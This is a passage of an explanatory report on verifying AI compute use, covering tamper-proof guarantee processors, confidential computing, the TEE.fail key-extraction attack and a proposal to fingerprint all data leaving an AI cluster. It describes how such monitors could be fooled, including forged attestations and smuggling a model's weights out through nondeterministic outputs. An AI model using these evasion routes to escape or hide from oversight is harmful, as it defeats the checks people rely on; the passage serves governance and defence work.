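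Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious version. They would add a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and seal both in a tamper-proof case. The processors on many chips could combine their records and certify that a model took fewer than, say, 10^25 operations to train, without revealing the exact number. If anyone tried to open the case, it would erase the secret keys.

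Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell confidential computing. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's Hopper chips, Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Large training runs are harder to protect. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the technology did not yet support jobs that used several AI chips. In January 2026 Nvidia announced protection across a rack of 72 chips, but a frontier run uses many racks.

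The signatures are also only as trustworthy as the hardware. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract signing keys from its main processor. A dishonest operator with such a key could forge the answer "none found". The tamper-proof case should prevent this, but it is still a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

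### Fingerprints of a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables instead of the chips. A device on every link between a data centre and the outside world would hash all the data passing through and send only the hashes to an auditor, while the operator kept the original data. Later, the auditor would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would repeat the computation and check that it produced the same result, without the auditor ever seeing the data.

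If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The operator also could not easily hide messages in the technical parts of the traffic, because the device would overwrite spare fields with random numbers that both sides helped generate, and release the data on a fixed schedule so that its timing could not carry a message. Optical splitters, which copy a light signal without processing it, would let each side check the other's equipment.

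The main weakness is that an operator could hide information in a model's answers. Repeating a computation does not always produce the same words, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a busy 200,000-chip cluster could use those differences to smuggle out 40 megabits per second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The design also depends on guards or sensors to ensure no other connection leaves the building. It is better at stopping an operator from removing a secretly trained model than at detecting the training.

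The storage looks affordable. For 100,000 chips that answer users' questions around the clock, the paper estimates 1,260 petabytes of data a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, that comes to about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The figure excludes backups, servers and electricity. But it also assumes that the data is packaged very wastefully, and better methods could cut the volume by orders of magnitude.

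Nobody has built the complete device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Stock exchanges and military networks already use many of the device's components. According to the paper, a demonstration would probably cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The proposal also creates a privacy problem, because the operator can answer the auditor's challenges only if it keeps everything its users sent and received, including their medical and legal questions, for as long as the agreement requires. Many AI companies promise to delete such data, and the GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data longer than necessary. A 30-day limit would cut the stored data to about a twelfth of the annual total, but the auditor would have to choose its samples within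 those 30 days. If evidence of a violation emerged later, the hashes would remain but the operator would no longer have the data to match them.
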